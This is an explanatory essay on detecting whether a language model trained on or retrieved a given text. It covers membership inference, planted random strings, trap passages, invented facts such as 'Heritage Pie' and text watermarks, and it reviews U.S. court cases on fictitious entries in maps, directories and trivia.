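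A server log lists every request for a page, with the time and usually the name of the program that made it. Some companies use different programs for different jobs. OpenAI's GPTBot, for example, collects text for training, while ChatGPT-User fetches pages when somebody asks a question. A visit from GPTBot makes later training on the page possible, while one from ChatGPT-User suggests retrieval. Only whoever runs the server has the full log, so a researcher using this check should plant the fact on their own site.

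Such a researcher could also get better evidence by editing the page than by removing it. If the site changed "one in 90,000" to "one in 70,000" and the chatbot gave the new figure a few days later, retrieval would be the only reasonable explanation. If the chatbot still gave the old figure, the result would be less informative, because that figure could come from the model's weights or from a stored copy of the page.

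Gemini's answer about blue light, from April 2024, shows how far the checks get with a real case.

1. **Dates.** The first blog post was at most six weeks old. Google would have had to collect it, train on it and release the model within that time, so this check points strongly to retrieval, unless the prompt supplied the answer.
2. **Links.** The complete conversation would show whether the user had mentioned blue light and whether Gemini linked to a Medium post. QOSHE reports that Osmanovic Thunström kept screenshots of some chatbots' answers. One with a link to Medium would come close to settling the matter.
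3. **Search switched off.** She doesn't mention trying this. It would have taken a few minutes at the time, but Google has since replaced the model, and a test of its successors wouldn't explain the old answer.
4. **Server logs.** Medium ran the server, so any record of a visit from Google would be in Medium's logs. Google could also have answered from a copy already in its search index, in which case there would be no visit to find at the time of the question.
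5. **Removal.** The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026 for "fabricated and non-authentic content". This came two years too late to test the original answer. News reports exposing the disease appeared the same month, so if a chatbot stopped repeating it that April, it may have found the exposures.

Only the first of these gives a result, but if Gemini's answer depended on the posts at all, that result makes retrieval by far the better explanation. The April answers are therefore very weak evidence about memorisation.

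According to Smithsonian magazine, ChatGPT was still liable to suggest bixonimania in 2025. By then the papers had been online for months and a journal article had cited one of them, so the dates do not rule out that a newer model had trained on all of this material.

Researchers could still test this with open models run offline. They would need models whose training data ended between May 2024 and March 2026, after the papers appeared and before the press exposed them. Their weights haven't changed since, so the articles from April 2026 can't affect the answers. The researchers would first describe the symptoms, then ask about bixonimania by name and about several newly invented, unpublished diseases.

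Most of the models would probably not recognise bixonimania, because there are so few pages about it. But if a model described it as a discolouration of the eyelids from blue light, and gave no similar description of the unpublished diseases, that would be good evidence that it had learned about bixonimania in training.

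## Planting made-up text to detect training on it

If a publisher suspects that a company trained a model on its encyclopedia, it needs a comparison like the one the unpublished diseases would provide. Ordinary text provides no such comparison, because outsiders can't know how the model would have behaved without the encyclopedia.

### Why low loss is weak evidence

Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest test measures the model's loss on the text and classifies it as training data if the loss is low enough. Researchers usually score such tests by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the test rates a random text from the training data as more likely to have been in it than a random text from outside. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

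On large pretrained models, most tests do little better than random guessing. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compared texts that Pythia models had already trained on with texts that came later in the same training run, so the two groups didn't differ in date or topic. Current tests had limited success at telling them apart. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) used a stronger method that needs far more computation because it involves training many reference models for comparison. Even then, the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

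Repeating a text helps detection less than one might expect. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counted copies of texts in the published training data of OLMo-2 and Pythia, and found no clear change in loss between one copy and 1,000. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that it can also be unclear whether a text counts as training data, since a text that was never in the collection may overlap heavily with one that was.

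Fine-tuning data is easier to detect than pretraining data. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, detected 46.7% of the news texts used to fine-tune a Llama 2 model, while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. A publisher whose encyclopedia was used in pretraining can't expect a detection rate close to that.

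In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that even a much more accurate test should not convince a judge, because the owner of the text also has to show that the test rarely gives a positive result when a developer didn't use the text. To show this, the owner would need to know how often a model trained without the text would have an equally low loss. That would require training the model again without the text, at enormous cost and without knowing what else was in the data.

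To test whether a model trained on a newspaper's old articles, researchers may compare them with articles published after the model's training ended. But the newer articles mention newer events, so the model may predict them worse whether or not it trained on the old ones. Researchers may also compare a published text with its unpublished drafts, but drafts are usually rougher, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that included Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still predict "Harry Potter" better than "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of news, reviews and fan writing about Harry Potter.

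### Leaving the choice to chance

An owner can avoid most of these problems by making a random choice before publishing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Later, the site measures a suspect model's loss on the real number and on the other numbers it could have drawn, and ranks them from lowest to highest. If it accuses the developer only when the real number is among the k lowest of N candidates, then

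false positive rate ≤ k / N

For any model that has had no contact with the number, only k of the N candidates can hold the k lowest places, and the site was equally likely to draw any of the N. The chance that it drew one of those k is therefore at most k/N. With 1,000 candidates, an owner who makes an accusation only when the number is among the lowest ten will accuse an innocent developer at most 1% of the time. The owner doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model.

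This guarantee requires a random draw, so an editor can't pick the candidate that looks best. It also requires that publishing the result not change any other text the developer collects. A meaningless string in a web page's hidden code should be safe, because nobody will read or quote it. A made-up fact may not be safe, since other sites may copy it, as Dictionary.com did with "esquivalience".

Historical fictitious entries don't meet the first condition. Christine Lindberg didn't pick "esquivalience" at random from a list of equally likely words, so nobody can calculate how often a model that wasn't trained on the entry would get it right by chance.

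### Random strings

The simplest trap is a string of random characters. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) added one such string to the end of many documents, trained small models on them and measured the loss on the string. They also measured the loss on strings generated the same way but not added to any document. The p-value is the share of these unused strings on which the model has a lower loss than on the added one.

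Adding the string to more documents strengthened the signal, though the gains were small beyond about 200 documents. Longer strings also worked better. The loss is averaged over tokens, so with more tokens it varies less among unused strings, and an unusually low value is easier to spot.

Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with lookalike characters, much as Genius marked its lyrics with two kinds of apostrophe. Readers see no difference, but the model's tokenizer splits the altered words into rare tokens. When several owners marked their documents this way, the marks weakened one another, which didn't happen with random strings.

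To test a large model, the researchers used strings that nobody had planted as traps. The strings were hashes, which are random-looking codes of fixed length that programs compute. People often paste them into questions on the programming site Stack Exchange, which was part of the training data for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. Hashes that appeared more than about 90 times in the data were reliably detectable. Some 128-character hashes stood out after as few as 12 appearances, while 32-character hashes gave a strong signal only after more than 100. Two long hashes gave weak signals despite appearing often, because they were repeated many times within the same document.

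The figure of 90 appearances seems to conflict with the finding that loss barely changed between one copy and 1,000. BLOOM's size probably explains part of the difference, but what the planted text was compared with probably explains more. Ordinary sentences vary a great deal in how predictable they are, which can hide a small drop in loss. Random strings of the same length are all about equally unpredictable, so the same drop is easier to see.

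Owners who planted nothing may still be able to use this method. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes testing models on random strings already in published text, such as those in code repositories, though a dictionary is unlikely to contain any. The paper reports 16,989 such strings in part of RefinedWeb, a training dataset of web pages.

### Repeated nonsense

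Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) took the idea for *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* from fictitious streets and dictionary words, but their traps were passages of text rather than made-up facts. They had a Llama 2 model generate the passages, which ranged from predictable to very odd, and inserted them into 7,500 public-domain books, one passage per book. They then trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on three trillion tokens, including these books.

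They tried several tests, and the best divided the trained model's loss on a trap by the loss of the Llama 2 model, which had not trained on the traps. This corrects for passages that are easy for any model to predict. The AUC depended on how long the trap was and how often it appeared in its book:

| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
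| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the bottom right-hand figure is of much practical use, but it required 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap. The average book had about 98,000 tokens, so adding that many copies would roughly double its length. The researchers suggest hiding the copies in a web page, where a crawler collects them but readers don't see them. They checked that Apache Nutch, the crawler software behind Common Crawl, picked up a trap from an invisible part of a page.

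Still, the traps did better than two existing methods of detecting training data, which had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52 on books without traps. Odd traps were easier to detect than predictable ones. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the oddest.

For a single author, an AUC of 0.748 is far from proof. It means that a published trap looks more suspicious than an unpublished one about 75% of the time. The author's trap would on average rank above only three quarters of a large set of unpublished ones, and a model that hadn't trained on it would give a result at least that good one time in four. The evidence would be much stronger for a publisher with 20 books, each with its own randomly drawn trap. If those traps ranked above 75% of the unpublished ones on average, the probability of that happening by chance would be below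 one in 10,000.

Deduplication can remove exact copies of a trap, so Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, varied the copies. They fine-tuned the same 1.3-billion-weight model on 100 books, each with ten copies of a 100-token trap. With identical copies, the AUC was 0.90. It fell only to 0.87 when they replaced four tokens in all but one of the copies. With 32 tokens replaced it was 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy. The model evidently pieced the trap together from overlapping fragments.

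Common deduplication programs look for identical runs of at least 50 tokens. The researchers could usually keep the shared runs below that length by spacing four replacements evenly through a trap. The AUCs of 0.90 and 0.87 are high partly because they come from fine-tuning on a small set of books, so comparing them is more informative than either figure alone.

### Heritage Pie

The trap closest to a mountweazel is an invented dish. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, built it as follows:

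1. They took a category, food, from FrameNet, a database that describes the meanings of words.
2. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, invent a plausible name: Heritage Pie.
3. They chose four attributes (country, protein, vegetable and fruit) and had GPT-4o-mini list 50 real options for each.
4. They drew one option from each list at random, which gave Argentina, pheasant, okra and papaya.
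5. They had a Llama model write many different documents about the pie.

One of the documents explains that this traditional dessert "has puzzled many international visitors".

To test a model, the researchers compared its loss on the planted fact with its loss on 1,000 control facts. A control fact describes the same pie with other options from the lists, such as France and turkey. The result is a z-score:

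z = (loss on the planted fact − mean loss on the control facts) / standard deviation of the losses on the control facts

Suppose the losses on the control facts have a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the loss on the planted fact is 3.4. Then z is −3, so the loss on the planted fact is three standard deviations below the control mean. Cui and colleagues counted any z below −1.7 as a detection, because a fact drawn at random would fall that low about 5% of the time.

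They first trained models with 160 million weights on 100 million tokens of ordinary text plus documents about the pie. With 256 or more documents, less than 0.1% of the training data, the signal passed the threshold for every document length they tried. With longer documents, fewer copies were enough. Giving the pie more attributes strengthened the signal, while placing the text inside existing documents made little difference. Documents that varied more in wording left a slightly weaker signal, but the gap narrowed as the number of documents grew.

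The signal also weakened when the researchers kept the same documents but increased the ordinary text to as much as a billion tokens. Larger models, with up to a billion weights, learned the pie better than the small model when there were 256 documents or fewer. With more documents, they did slightly worse than it, though every model learned the pie well.

For a more realistic test, Cui and colleagues took the finished OLMo-7B, already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about Heritage Pie. The z-score was −5.374. They then trained the model on quiz questions, so that it would answer in the usual way, and asked it about each of the four attributes 100 times. On average, 76.5% of the answers contained the right option.

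Testers can use this trap on commercial chatbots by asking questions, since these chatbots often don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate a loss. Search has to be off, as in other tests of what a model learned in training.

### The odds of a lucky match

An innocent model can still name the right attributes by luck, and the random draw makes it possible to calculate how often. Four lists of 50 options give

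50 × 50 × 50 × 50 = 6,250,000

equally likely combinations. A model that has never met the pie gives its answers without any information about the draw. If it settles on one combination, the probability that the researchers drew that combination is one in 6.25 million.

It makes no difference if some answers are much more popular than others. Let q(c) be the probability that the innocent model answers with combination c. The chance of a match is then

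Σ q(c) × 1/6,250,000 = 1/6,250,000

because the q(c) add up to 1. A model that always guesses France and beef has the same chance as one that picks at random from the lists. (If it sometimes gives answers that aren't on the lists, its chance is even lower.)

The calculation fails if the planter picks the details by instinct, because the details a person finds plausible tend to be the ones a model would generate anyway. Suppose the planter and a model that wasn't trained on the planted text would each choose France 60% of the time. Both would choose France in 36% of cases, so a match on the country would be very weak evidence of training. If the planter drew the country at random, the chance of a match would be 2%.

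Partial matches count too, provided that the planter decides on the rule beforehand:

| Attributes matched out of four | Chance for an innocent model |
|---|---|
| All four | 1 in 6.25 million |
| At least three | About 1 in 32,000 |
| At least two | About 1 in 430 |
| At least one | About 1 in 13 |

Cui and colleagues report only the average across the four attributes, 76.5%, which doesn't show that the model knew all of them. It could have named three every time and the fourth almost never. But it must have given the right option more than half the time for at least three attributes, because with only two above half, the average could not exceed 75%. If each answer named a single option, the result therefore belongs in the first or second row of the table.

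Asking each question 100 times did not produce 100 independent pieces of evidence about training. A model not trained on the made-up text might still strongly associate pies with Argentina and give that answer 90 times out of 100. If the country drawn at random happened to be Argentina, the model would be right 90 times. Treating each answer as an independent guess with a 2% chance of success would put the probability of this result far below one in a trillion. The real chance was 2%, because the only random event that mattered was the single draw of a country. Repeating the question measures how consistently the model gives an answer, but it doesn't reduce the chance that the answer matches the draw by coincidence.

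Repeated rounds of questions can weaken the evidence if the planter counts an attribute as matched whenever the right option appears at least once. If a model that never trained on the planted text names ten different countries, ten proteins, ten vegetables and ten fruits over 100 rounds, it has covered 10,000 combinations, and its chance of a full match rises to one in 625. It is safer to count only the most common answer to each question.

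The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from a z-score. No test based on this draw can support odds longer than one in 6.25 million. Cui and colleagues report a z of 15.78 for the answers to the questions, which on a normal curve would imply a far smaller probability. Even the z of −5.374 would correspond to about one in 26 million. Both z-scores describe how far the planted fact stands out, and neither should be converted into the probability that a model did not train on the planted text. The planter can get longer odds by making more draws. For example, adding a second invented dish with its own four attributes would reduce the chance of matching everything to about one in 39 trillion.

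### Deduplication and later training

A trap is useless if the developer removes it before training. Cui and colleagues put three kinds of trap into ten million tokens of ordinary text and ran three filters on it. The first removed identical passages of 50 words or more, and the second looked for nearly identical documents. The third, which they designed themselves to imitate a developer who wants to remove traps, looked for phrases that were unusual in how often they appeared and how hard they were for a model to predict.

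| Trap | Identical passages | Near-identical documents | Filter aimed at traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string, 10 characters | Survived | Survived | Caught |
| Repeated passage, 100 tokens | About half removed | Survived | Caught |
| Heritage Pie, 25 different documents | Survived | Survived | Survived |

The random strings passed the first filter because they were so short. Wei and colleagues got their best results with strings of 128 characters, which might be long enough for such a filter to remove. The comparison did not include fuzzy traps, but they should pass the first filter if the replacements are well spaced.

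Heritage Pie survived because the longest phrase its documents shared, "The Heritage Pie is a", occurred only five times. But the third filter checked phrases, not facts. A developer could instead search for names that appear on only one website, or ask a model to flag dishes that no cookbook mentions. Cui and colleagues didn't test such methods. A good mountweazel would be hard to catch this way without also discarding real but obscure entries.

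Further training can also weaken a trap. Training OLMo-7B on the quiz questions moved its z-score for the pie only from −5.374 to −4.6. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because commercial developers train their models on much more than one round of quiz questions. There is less evidence about random strings. Wei and colleagues left open whether further training weakens them, and Cui and colleagues cite earlier research in which random strings faded more than facts in ordinary language. This fits the findings on repetition in the OLMo experiments, where facts stated in varied ways also faded more slowly.

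Compressing a model weakens detection less. When Meeus and colleagues stored each of their model's weights in only four bits, the AUC for the longest and most repeated traps fell from 0.748 to 0.697.

### Marks that add no falsehoods

Owners can also mark a text by changing its wording. Most methods have a language model rewrite the text while a secret key influences its choice of words. For example, the key may split the possible next tokens into two halves at each point, and the rewriting model chooses more often from one half. The result reads normally, but a model trained on enough of it becomes slightly more likely to make the same choices, which the owner can test for with the key. Here the key is what is drawn at random, so the same reasoning protects innocent developers.

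Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No Trace*, tested a method called TRACE, which rewrites text with Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark. The text's owner can then detect training on it using only the suspect model's answers. TRACE scores the words a model would be most uncertain about, because a slight preference can affect the choice there. It detected fine-tuning on four sets of questions and answers in three models with 3 to 7 billion weights. In one case the p-value was 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴, and it was still 3 × 10⁻³⁶ after further training on 2.94 million unmarked examples.

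Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, made smaller changes. They drew a secret list of 250 pairs of common words at random, such as "below" and "prevent", and had GPT-5 edit the text so that the words in each pair appeared together more often. They then collected 20,000 answers from the suspect model and checked which word pairs appeared together unusually often. Fisher's exact test gives the chance that 250 random pairs would include at least as many of these unusually frequent pairs as the secret list does.

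They fine-tuned four models, with 2 to 9 billion weights, on sets of 1,000 exam questions. At the 5% level, their method detected the marked text in 58 of 60 runs, compared with 36 of 60 for TRACE. They could detect marked text in all four models when it was only 3.3% of the fine-tuning data, but only in the two larger models when it was 0.7%.

Neither method requires the owner to invent anything, but rewriting can introduce errors by accident. Huang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each edited exam question still had the same answer. On one of the tests, it judged that about 96% did, compared with 82 to 84% for two methods that rewrite everything. Some of those judgments may have been wrong. But even if editing changed the meaning of only 1% of the entries in a dictionary of 50,000 words, it would leave 500 errors, which would harm readers more than a single fake entry like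 "esquivalience". An editor who marks a reference work this way has to check every change.

In pretraining, these marks are much harder to detect. In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) used the invented news stories and articles from FictionalQA, half of them rewritten with one key and half with another. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on about 10 billion tokens that included these documents. When the marked documents appeared once, the signal was indistinguishable from chance. When they were repeated 8 or 16 times, the signal was clear in a model trained from scratch but weaker when training started from an existing model.

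They also found that a key can, by chance, wrongly indicate that a model trained on marked text. One of their two keys tended to score high even on models that hadn't. To get a valid p-value, they ranked the real key's score among the scores of a million random keys. This keeps the false positive rate at the chosen level on average across keys, but an owner who happens to draw a high-scoring key will still get false positives more often. The researchers suggest testing keys on unmarked models first and keeping those that don't tend to score high.

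In the same experiments, ordinary loss-based tests were almost perfect, even when the model had seen the documents only once. The tests did better than the poor results for membership inference would suggest because the task was easier. The researchers tested hundreds of documents at a time instead of one, so small differences in loss could add up. They also had either similar documents that they knew the model had not seen or other models for comparison, and a publisher testing a commercial model usually has neither.

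### What researchers have shown on large models

None of these studies planted a trap and then found it in a commercial model. The largest model tested was BLOOM, from 2022. Wei and colleagues used hashes that were already in its training data, and they could measure its loss directly because the model is open. Meeus and colleagues came closest to a commercial amount of data, with three trillion tokens, but their model was small. The largest model tested with made-up facts had seven billion weights. The largest tested with rewritten text had nine billion, but it was only fine-tuned on that text.

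The Heritage Pie test on OLMo-7B was also less demanding than it sounds, because the 1,000 documents made up about half a percent of the text in a short final round of training. If they had been spread through the original 2.5 trillion tokens, they would have been about one part in four or five million, and the model would have had a long time to forget them.

The number of documents needed probably doesn't grow in proportion to the training data, however. In the small models, the pie needed 256 documents in 100 million tokens, or about one in every 390,000 tokens. At that rate, an owner would have to publish more than 25 million documents for a ten-trillion-token collection. But BLOOM trained on at least 341 billion tokens, and 90 appearances of a hash were enough. At one in every 3.8 billion tokens, the hashes were nearly 10,000 times rarer than the pie documents. BLOOM also had about 1,100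 times as many weights as the small models, and larger models generally remember rare text better.

A few hundred varied documents might therefore be enough to plant a made-up fact in one of the largest models of 2026, but this estimate is extrapolated from hashes, which are a different kind of text. Researchers can check parts of it more cheaply on open models. *Hubble* (2025) describes a set of models whose developers inserted chosen texts into the training data and controlled how often each appeared, so researchers can test a detection method without training a model themselves. To test a commercial model, an owner would have to publish the documents, wait for the company to collect them and train a new model, and then ask that model about the pie.

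## What a detected trap proves about copying

Suppose an owner does all this, and the commercial model answers that Heritage Pie comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya. That is good evidence that text about the pie reached the model. To accuse the company of unlawful copying, though, the owner has to establish five things:

1. The trap was unique to the owner's work.
2. The model reproduces it more often than luck would explain.
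3. The model got it from the owner's copy.
4. The company had no permission to copy.
5. The copying was against the law.

American courts have heard this kind of argument in cases about maps, phone books and trivia. The owners usually proved copying, but several still lost.

### Uniqueness and luck

A trap is useful only if an honest competitor could not have found the same item elsewhere. Agloe, the invented village in New York State, may have failed this test. *As a Matter of Fact* (Kett, 2021), a survey of how courts treat fictitious entries, recounts that the two mapmakers found Agloe on a Rand McNally map and threatened to sue. Rand McNally replied that the county's records showed an Agloe General Store at that spot. Residents dispute that there was ever a store, but if the records listed one, Rand McNally could have added the name without copying a map. An owner should therefore check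 that a trap is unique both when planting it and before accusing anyone of copying. A restaurant could start selling a dish called Heritage Pie, for example, but it would be unlikely to contain pheasant and papaya, so those ingredients are better evidence of copying than the name.

Chance could hardly explain the matching errors in *Rockford Map Publishers, Inc. v. Directory Service Co. of Colorado, Inc.*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit decided in 1985. Rockford Map published maps showing who owned each piece of land in rural counties. It gave some owners false middle initials that spelled "Rockford Map Inc." when read down the page. It repeated these 14 letters in four Illinois townships, for a total of 56 false initials, and a rival's maps had 54 of them. If the rival had chosen 56 initials at random, about two would have matched.

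The rival had paid someone to check Rockford's maps against the county land records. She spent about 75 hours on this, but at most two of the false initials disappeared.

Luck is a more serious objection with a language model, because a model will often make up an answer it hasn't learned. Fred Worth, who wrote trivia encyclopedias, invented the first name "Philip" for the television detective Columbo and later found it in the board game Trivial Pursuit. The name would be a poor trap for a chatbot, because Philip is common and a model making up a first name for Columbo might well produce it. A random draw like the one for Heritage Pie largely removes this problem.

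### Somebody else's copy

Worth's invention has also spread beyond his books. According to Trivia Hall of Fame's *Secret Stuff*, a Peugeot advertisement called "Lt Philip Columbo" the most famous driver of its convertible, and a charity cookbook used the name next to a pumpkin lasagna recipe from Peter Falk, the actor who played him. A chatbot that gives the name today could have learned it from these, from the game or from the many articles about the lawsuit. Its answer would be evidence that the name started with Worth, but very weak evidence that anyone trained the model on his encyclopedias.

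Genius faced this objection over its song lyrics. Google said it licensed lyrics from other companies, and one of them, LyricFind, said Genius's examples also appeared on many other lyrics sites. Its staff might have copied them from one of those sites without knowing their origin. The pattern of apostrophes was strong evidence that the transcriptions began at Genius, but it could not show how many sites they passed through before reaching Google.

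A trap's route into the training data matters legally because a third party may have copied the owner's words or only the invented fact. A developer that trains on a website's unauthorized copy of a whole encyclopedia article has still copied the encyclopedia's text. But if a blogger describes Heritage Pie in her own words, a developer that trains on her blog has copied her text instead. A model could name the right ingredients in either case, so the owner should also test whether it reproduces the wording around the trap.

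Google's test of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in December 2010 shows how indirectly planted material can reach another product. Google had noticed that Bing returned the same pages as Google for odd misspellings, even when Bing hadn't corrected the spelling. As Search Engine Land's *Google* reports, Google then made up about 100 searches that almost nobody would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and forced an unrelated page to the top of its own results for each. About 20 engineers ran the searches at home in Microsoft's browser, with the Bing toolbar and a feature called Suggested Sites switched on, and clicked on the planted results. Within two weeks, some of those pages began to appear on Bing for the same searches, between seven and nine depending on when Google checked.

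These pages had nothing to do with the search terms, so coincidence was not a plausible explanation. Microsoft instead objected to the word "copying." Harry Shum, a Microsoft executive, told Search Engine Land for its follow-up article, *Bing*, "We're not copying but watching users." In a statement reported in eWeek's *Microsoft*, the company called the test a form of click fraud and said users' click data was one of 1,000 signals it considered. The test showed that Google's results could influence Bing's through users' clicks, but not that Bing collected Google's result pages directly.

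Similarly, a subscriber might paste an encyclopedia article into a chatbot conversation, and the company that runs the chatbot might later train a model on it. The model could then reproduce the article's trap even though the company's crawler had never visited the encyclopedia.

Owners can narrow down how a fictitious entry reached a model by planting different versions of it. A publisher could pick one set of ingredients for its public website, another for the data it licenses and a third for its subscribers' edition. If a model gave the website's version, the licensed data would be an unlikely source, though the model could have learned the entry from someone else's copy of the website.

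A trap that exists only briefly leaves less time for this. In August 2008, Slovakia's weather service suspected a commercial site of taking its data, so it changed the temperature it reported for the mountain Chopok from 9.5 °C to 1 °C. The commercial site soon showed 1 °C too. Such a brief trap can work for a chatbot that searches the web, but not for training, which takes months. Before treating any answer as evidence of training, the owner has to rule out retrieval with the checks described for bixonimania, such as switching off search.

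### Permission

Even a direct copy may be legal. Tele Atlas could have used Moat Lane, the invented London street, to prove that Google's map came from its own, but it would have had no grounds for complaint because Google was using the data legally.

A publisher that sells data to many customers may find it hard to check whether an AI company had permission to copy its articles. The articles can reach the company through a database vendor or a news partner whose contract allows it to pass them on. Licensed and stolen copies contain the same trap unless the publisher planted different versions, so the evidence of permission has to come from contracts. Even a company with a licence to show an encyclopedia's articles in search answers doesn't necessarily have permission to train a model on them.

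In the Bing case, permission came from users, who were told on the installation page that the toolbar would collect their searches and the websites they visited. Google had not agreed to this, but it was unclear whether it needed to. Amit Singhal, who oversaw Google's ranking system, called the practice cheating but hesitated to call it illegal, since Google still had all its own results.

In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991), a U.S. Supreme Court case about telephone directories, Rural could prove both the copying and the lack of permission. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, had refused to license its listings to Feist, which was making a directory for a larger area. Feist took them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to detect copying. Both lower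 courts ruled in Rural's favour, but the Supreme Court ruled against it.

### False facts in court

The Supreme Court reversed those rulings because copyright protects original expression, not facts. An original way of selecting or arranging facts can be protected, but Rural had listed its subscribers' names, towns and numbers in alphabetical order, and the justices found nothing original in that. The four fictitious listings were evidence of copying, but proof of copying made no difference to the result.

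Rockford Map had won six years earlier on the theory that copyright protected its arrangement of land records on a map. The trial court awarded it $250 in damages and about $22,000 in legal fees. The false initials helped show that the rival had used Rockford's maps as templates, but Rockford's win did not depend on owning the initials.

In *Nester's Map & Guide Corp. v. Hagstrom Map Co.* (1992), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York rejected the argument that a trap, unlike a real listing, is protected by copyright as fiction because somebody made it up. Nester's published a guide for taxi drivers that gave building numbers at selected cross streets. Most of the numbers were deliberately approximate, both to catch copiers and to be easier to remember. The judge reasoned that if false facts mixed in with true ones counted as fiction, nobody could safely copy the true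 ones, because any entry might be invented.

Nester's nevertheless won on its street listings. The judge found that choosing the most useful cross streets and assigning numbers to them took enough creativity for copyright. Nearly all of the 422 addresses in Hagstrom's guide came from the 920 in Nester's. Hagstrom had conceded the copying for the purposes of the ruling, so Nester's didn't need a trap to prove it. Nester's lost on its table of distances to other towns. The distances weren't creative, since its president had roughly measured them on a map with a ruler, and many of Hagstrom's figures were different anyway.

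Nester's won the case, although it is sometimes cited as a simple loss for the owner of the false facts. The deliberate inaccuracies helped Nester's win because the judge treated them as choices in arranging a list. A dictionary that adds one invented word to an alphabetical list has a much weaker argument of this kind.

Kett calls the broader rule factual estoppel. Someone who presents a statement to the public as fact can't later claim it as fiction to stop others from using it. Courts apply the rule unevenly, and some also ask whether the copier reasonably relied on the statement being true. Reasonable reliance is harder to show once an entry has been exposed as fictitious. A company that copied "esquivalience" in 2002 could plausibly claim to have believed the dictionary, but one that collected the definition in 2026, along with hundreds of articles explaining that it was a trap, would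 have more trouble making that claim.

In *De Acosta v. Brown* (1944), by contrast, the court protected a love interest that a screenwriter had invented for Clara Barton, the founder of the American Red Cross. Kett suggests that some fictitious entries show the same kind of authorship, and that Mountweazel's biography would look like any other fiction outside an encyclopedia. This argument seems reasonable when someone copies a whole biography word for word, but it is much less convincing when a chatbot merely answers that Mountweazel was a photographer from Ohio, since the encyclopedia presented that as fact.

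Worth based his case on ordinary trivia. In *Worth v. Selchow & Righter Co.* (1987), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered his claim that 1,675 questions in the original edition of Trivial Pursuit, or 27.9%, came from one of his books. He sought $300 million. The game's creators didn't deny that they had consulted his encyclopedias, along with many other sources, so the planted name "Philip" could prove only what they had already admitted. The court upheld the ruling against Worth. He had arranged facts alphabetically under headings, and the game turned them into questions on cards, so the two shared mostly the facts themselves.

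Another mapmaker had evidence from far more traps but no more success in court. In *Alexandria Drafting Co. v. Andrew H. Amsterdam* (1997), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania heard that invented streets and other traps from Alexandria's maps appeared 81 times across five of a competitor's products. The judge found the copying "clear, beyond cavil", but ruled that even an invented street counts as a fact, which copyright doesn't protect. The only originality he found in the copied material was the order of eighteen street names in a list, which was too small a part of the atlas to matter. The parties later settled and the court vacated the opinion, so it isn't binding, but its reasoning on false facts follows the New York decision.

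Genius had a different weakness, because songwriters and music publishers owned the rights to the lyrics, and Google had a licence through LyricFind. Genius therefore sued for breach of its website's terms of use, which prohibited commercial copying, and for unfair competition. Federal courts held that these were in substance copyright claims and that federal copyright law overrode them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. The apostrophes showed where the transcriptions came from, as Genius intended, but that proof didn't give Genius a right to control them.

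Britain's national mapping agency, the Ordnance Survey, was much more successful. In 2001 the Automobile Association agreed to pay it £20 million to settle a dispute over copied maps. The Ordnance Survey denied planting deliberate mistakes and pointed to features of style such as the widths of the roads. The settlement doesn't establish what a court would have decided, but the width of a line on a map is a choice about how to draw a road, so this evidence is closer to what copyright protects than an invented street is.

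A developer that collects an encyclopedia for training copies whole articles, including their wording, even if the model can later repeat only one invented fact about a pie. The encyclopedia's owner can sue over the articles and use the invented fact to help show that the developer had them. The developer can then argue fair use, an American defence that allows some copying without permission. Whether that defence succeeds depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original, which a trap does little to establish.

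### Test pages and AI search

The best-known traps set for AI companies so far concern scraping, the automated collection of web pages, rather than training. In October 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Perplexity and three companies that it accused of scraping data. According to the complaint, Reddit had created a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and Perplexity's answers included its contents within hours. The trap relied on this restricted access, so the post didn't have to be false.

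If that account is right, the post is strong evidence that Perplexity got Reddit's content through Google's search results, though it doesn't show which company collected it. The speed also suggests retrieval rather than training. Such evidence suited Reddit's purposes, because its users own what they write and its main complaint was that the companies had bypassed technical barriers to reach the content.

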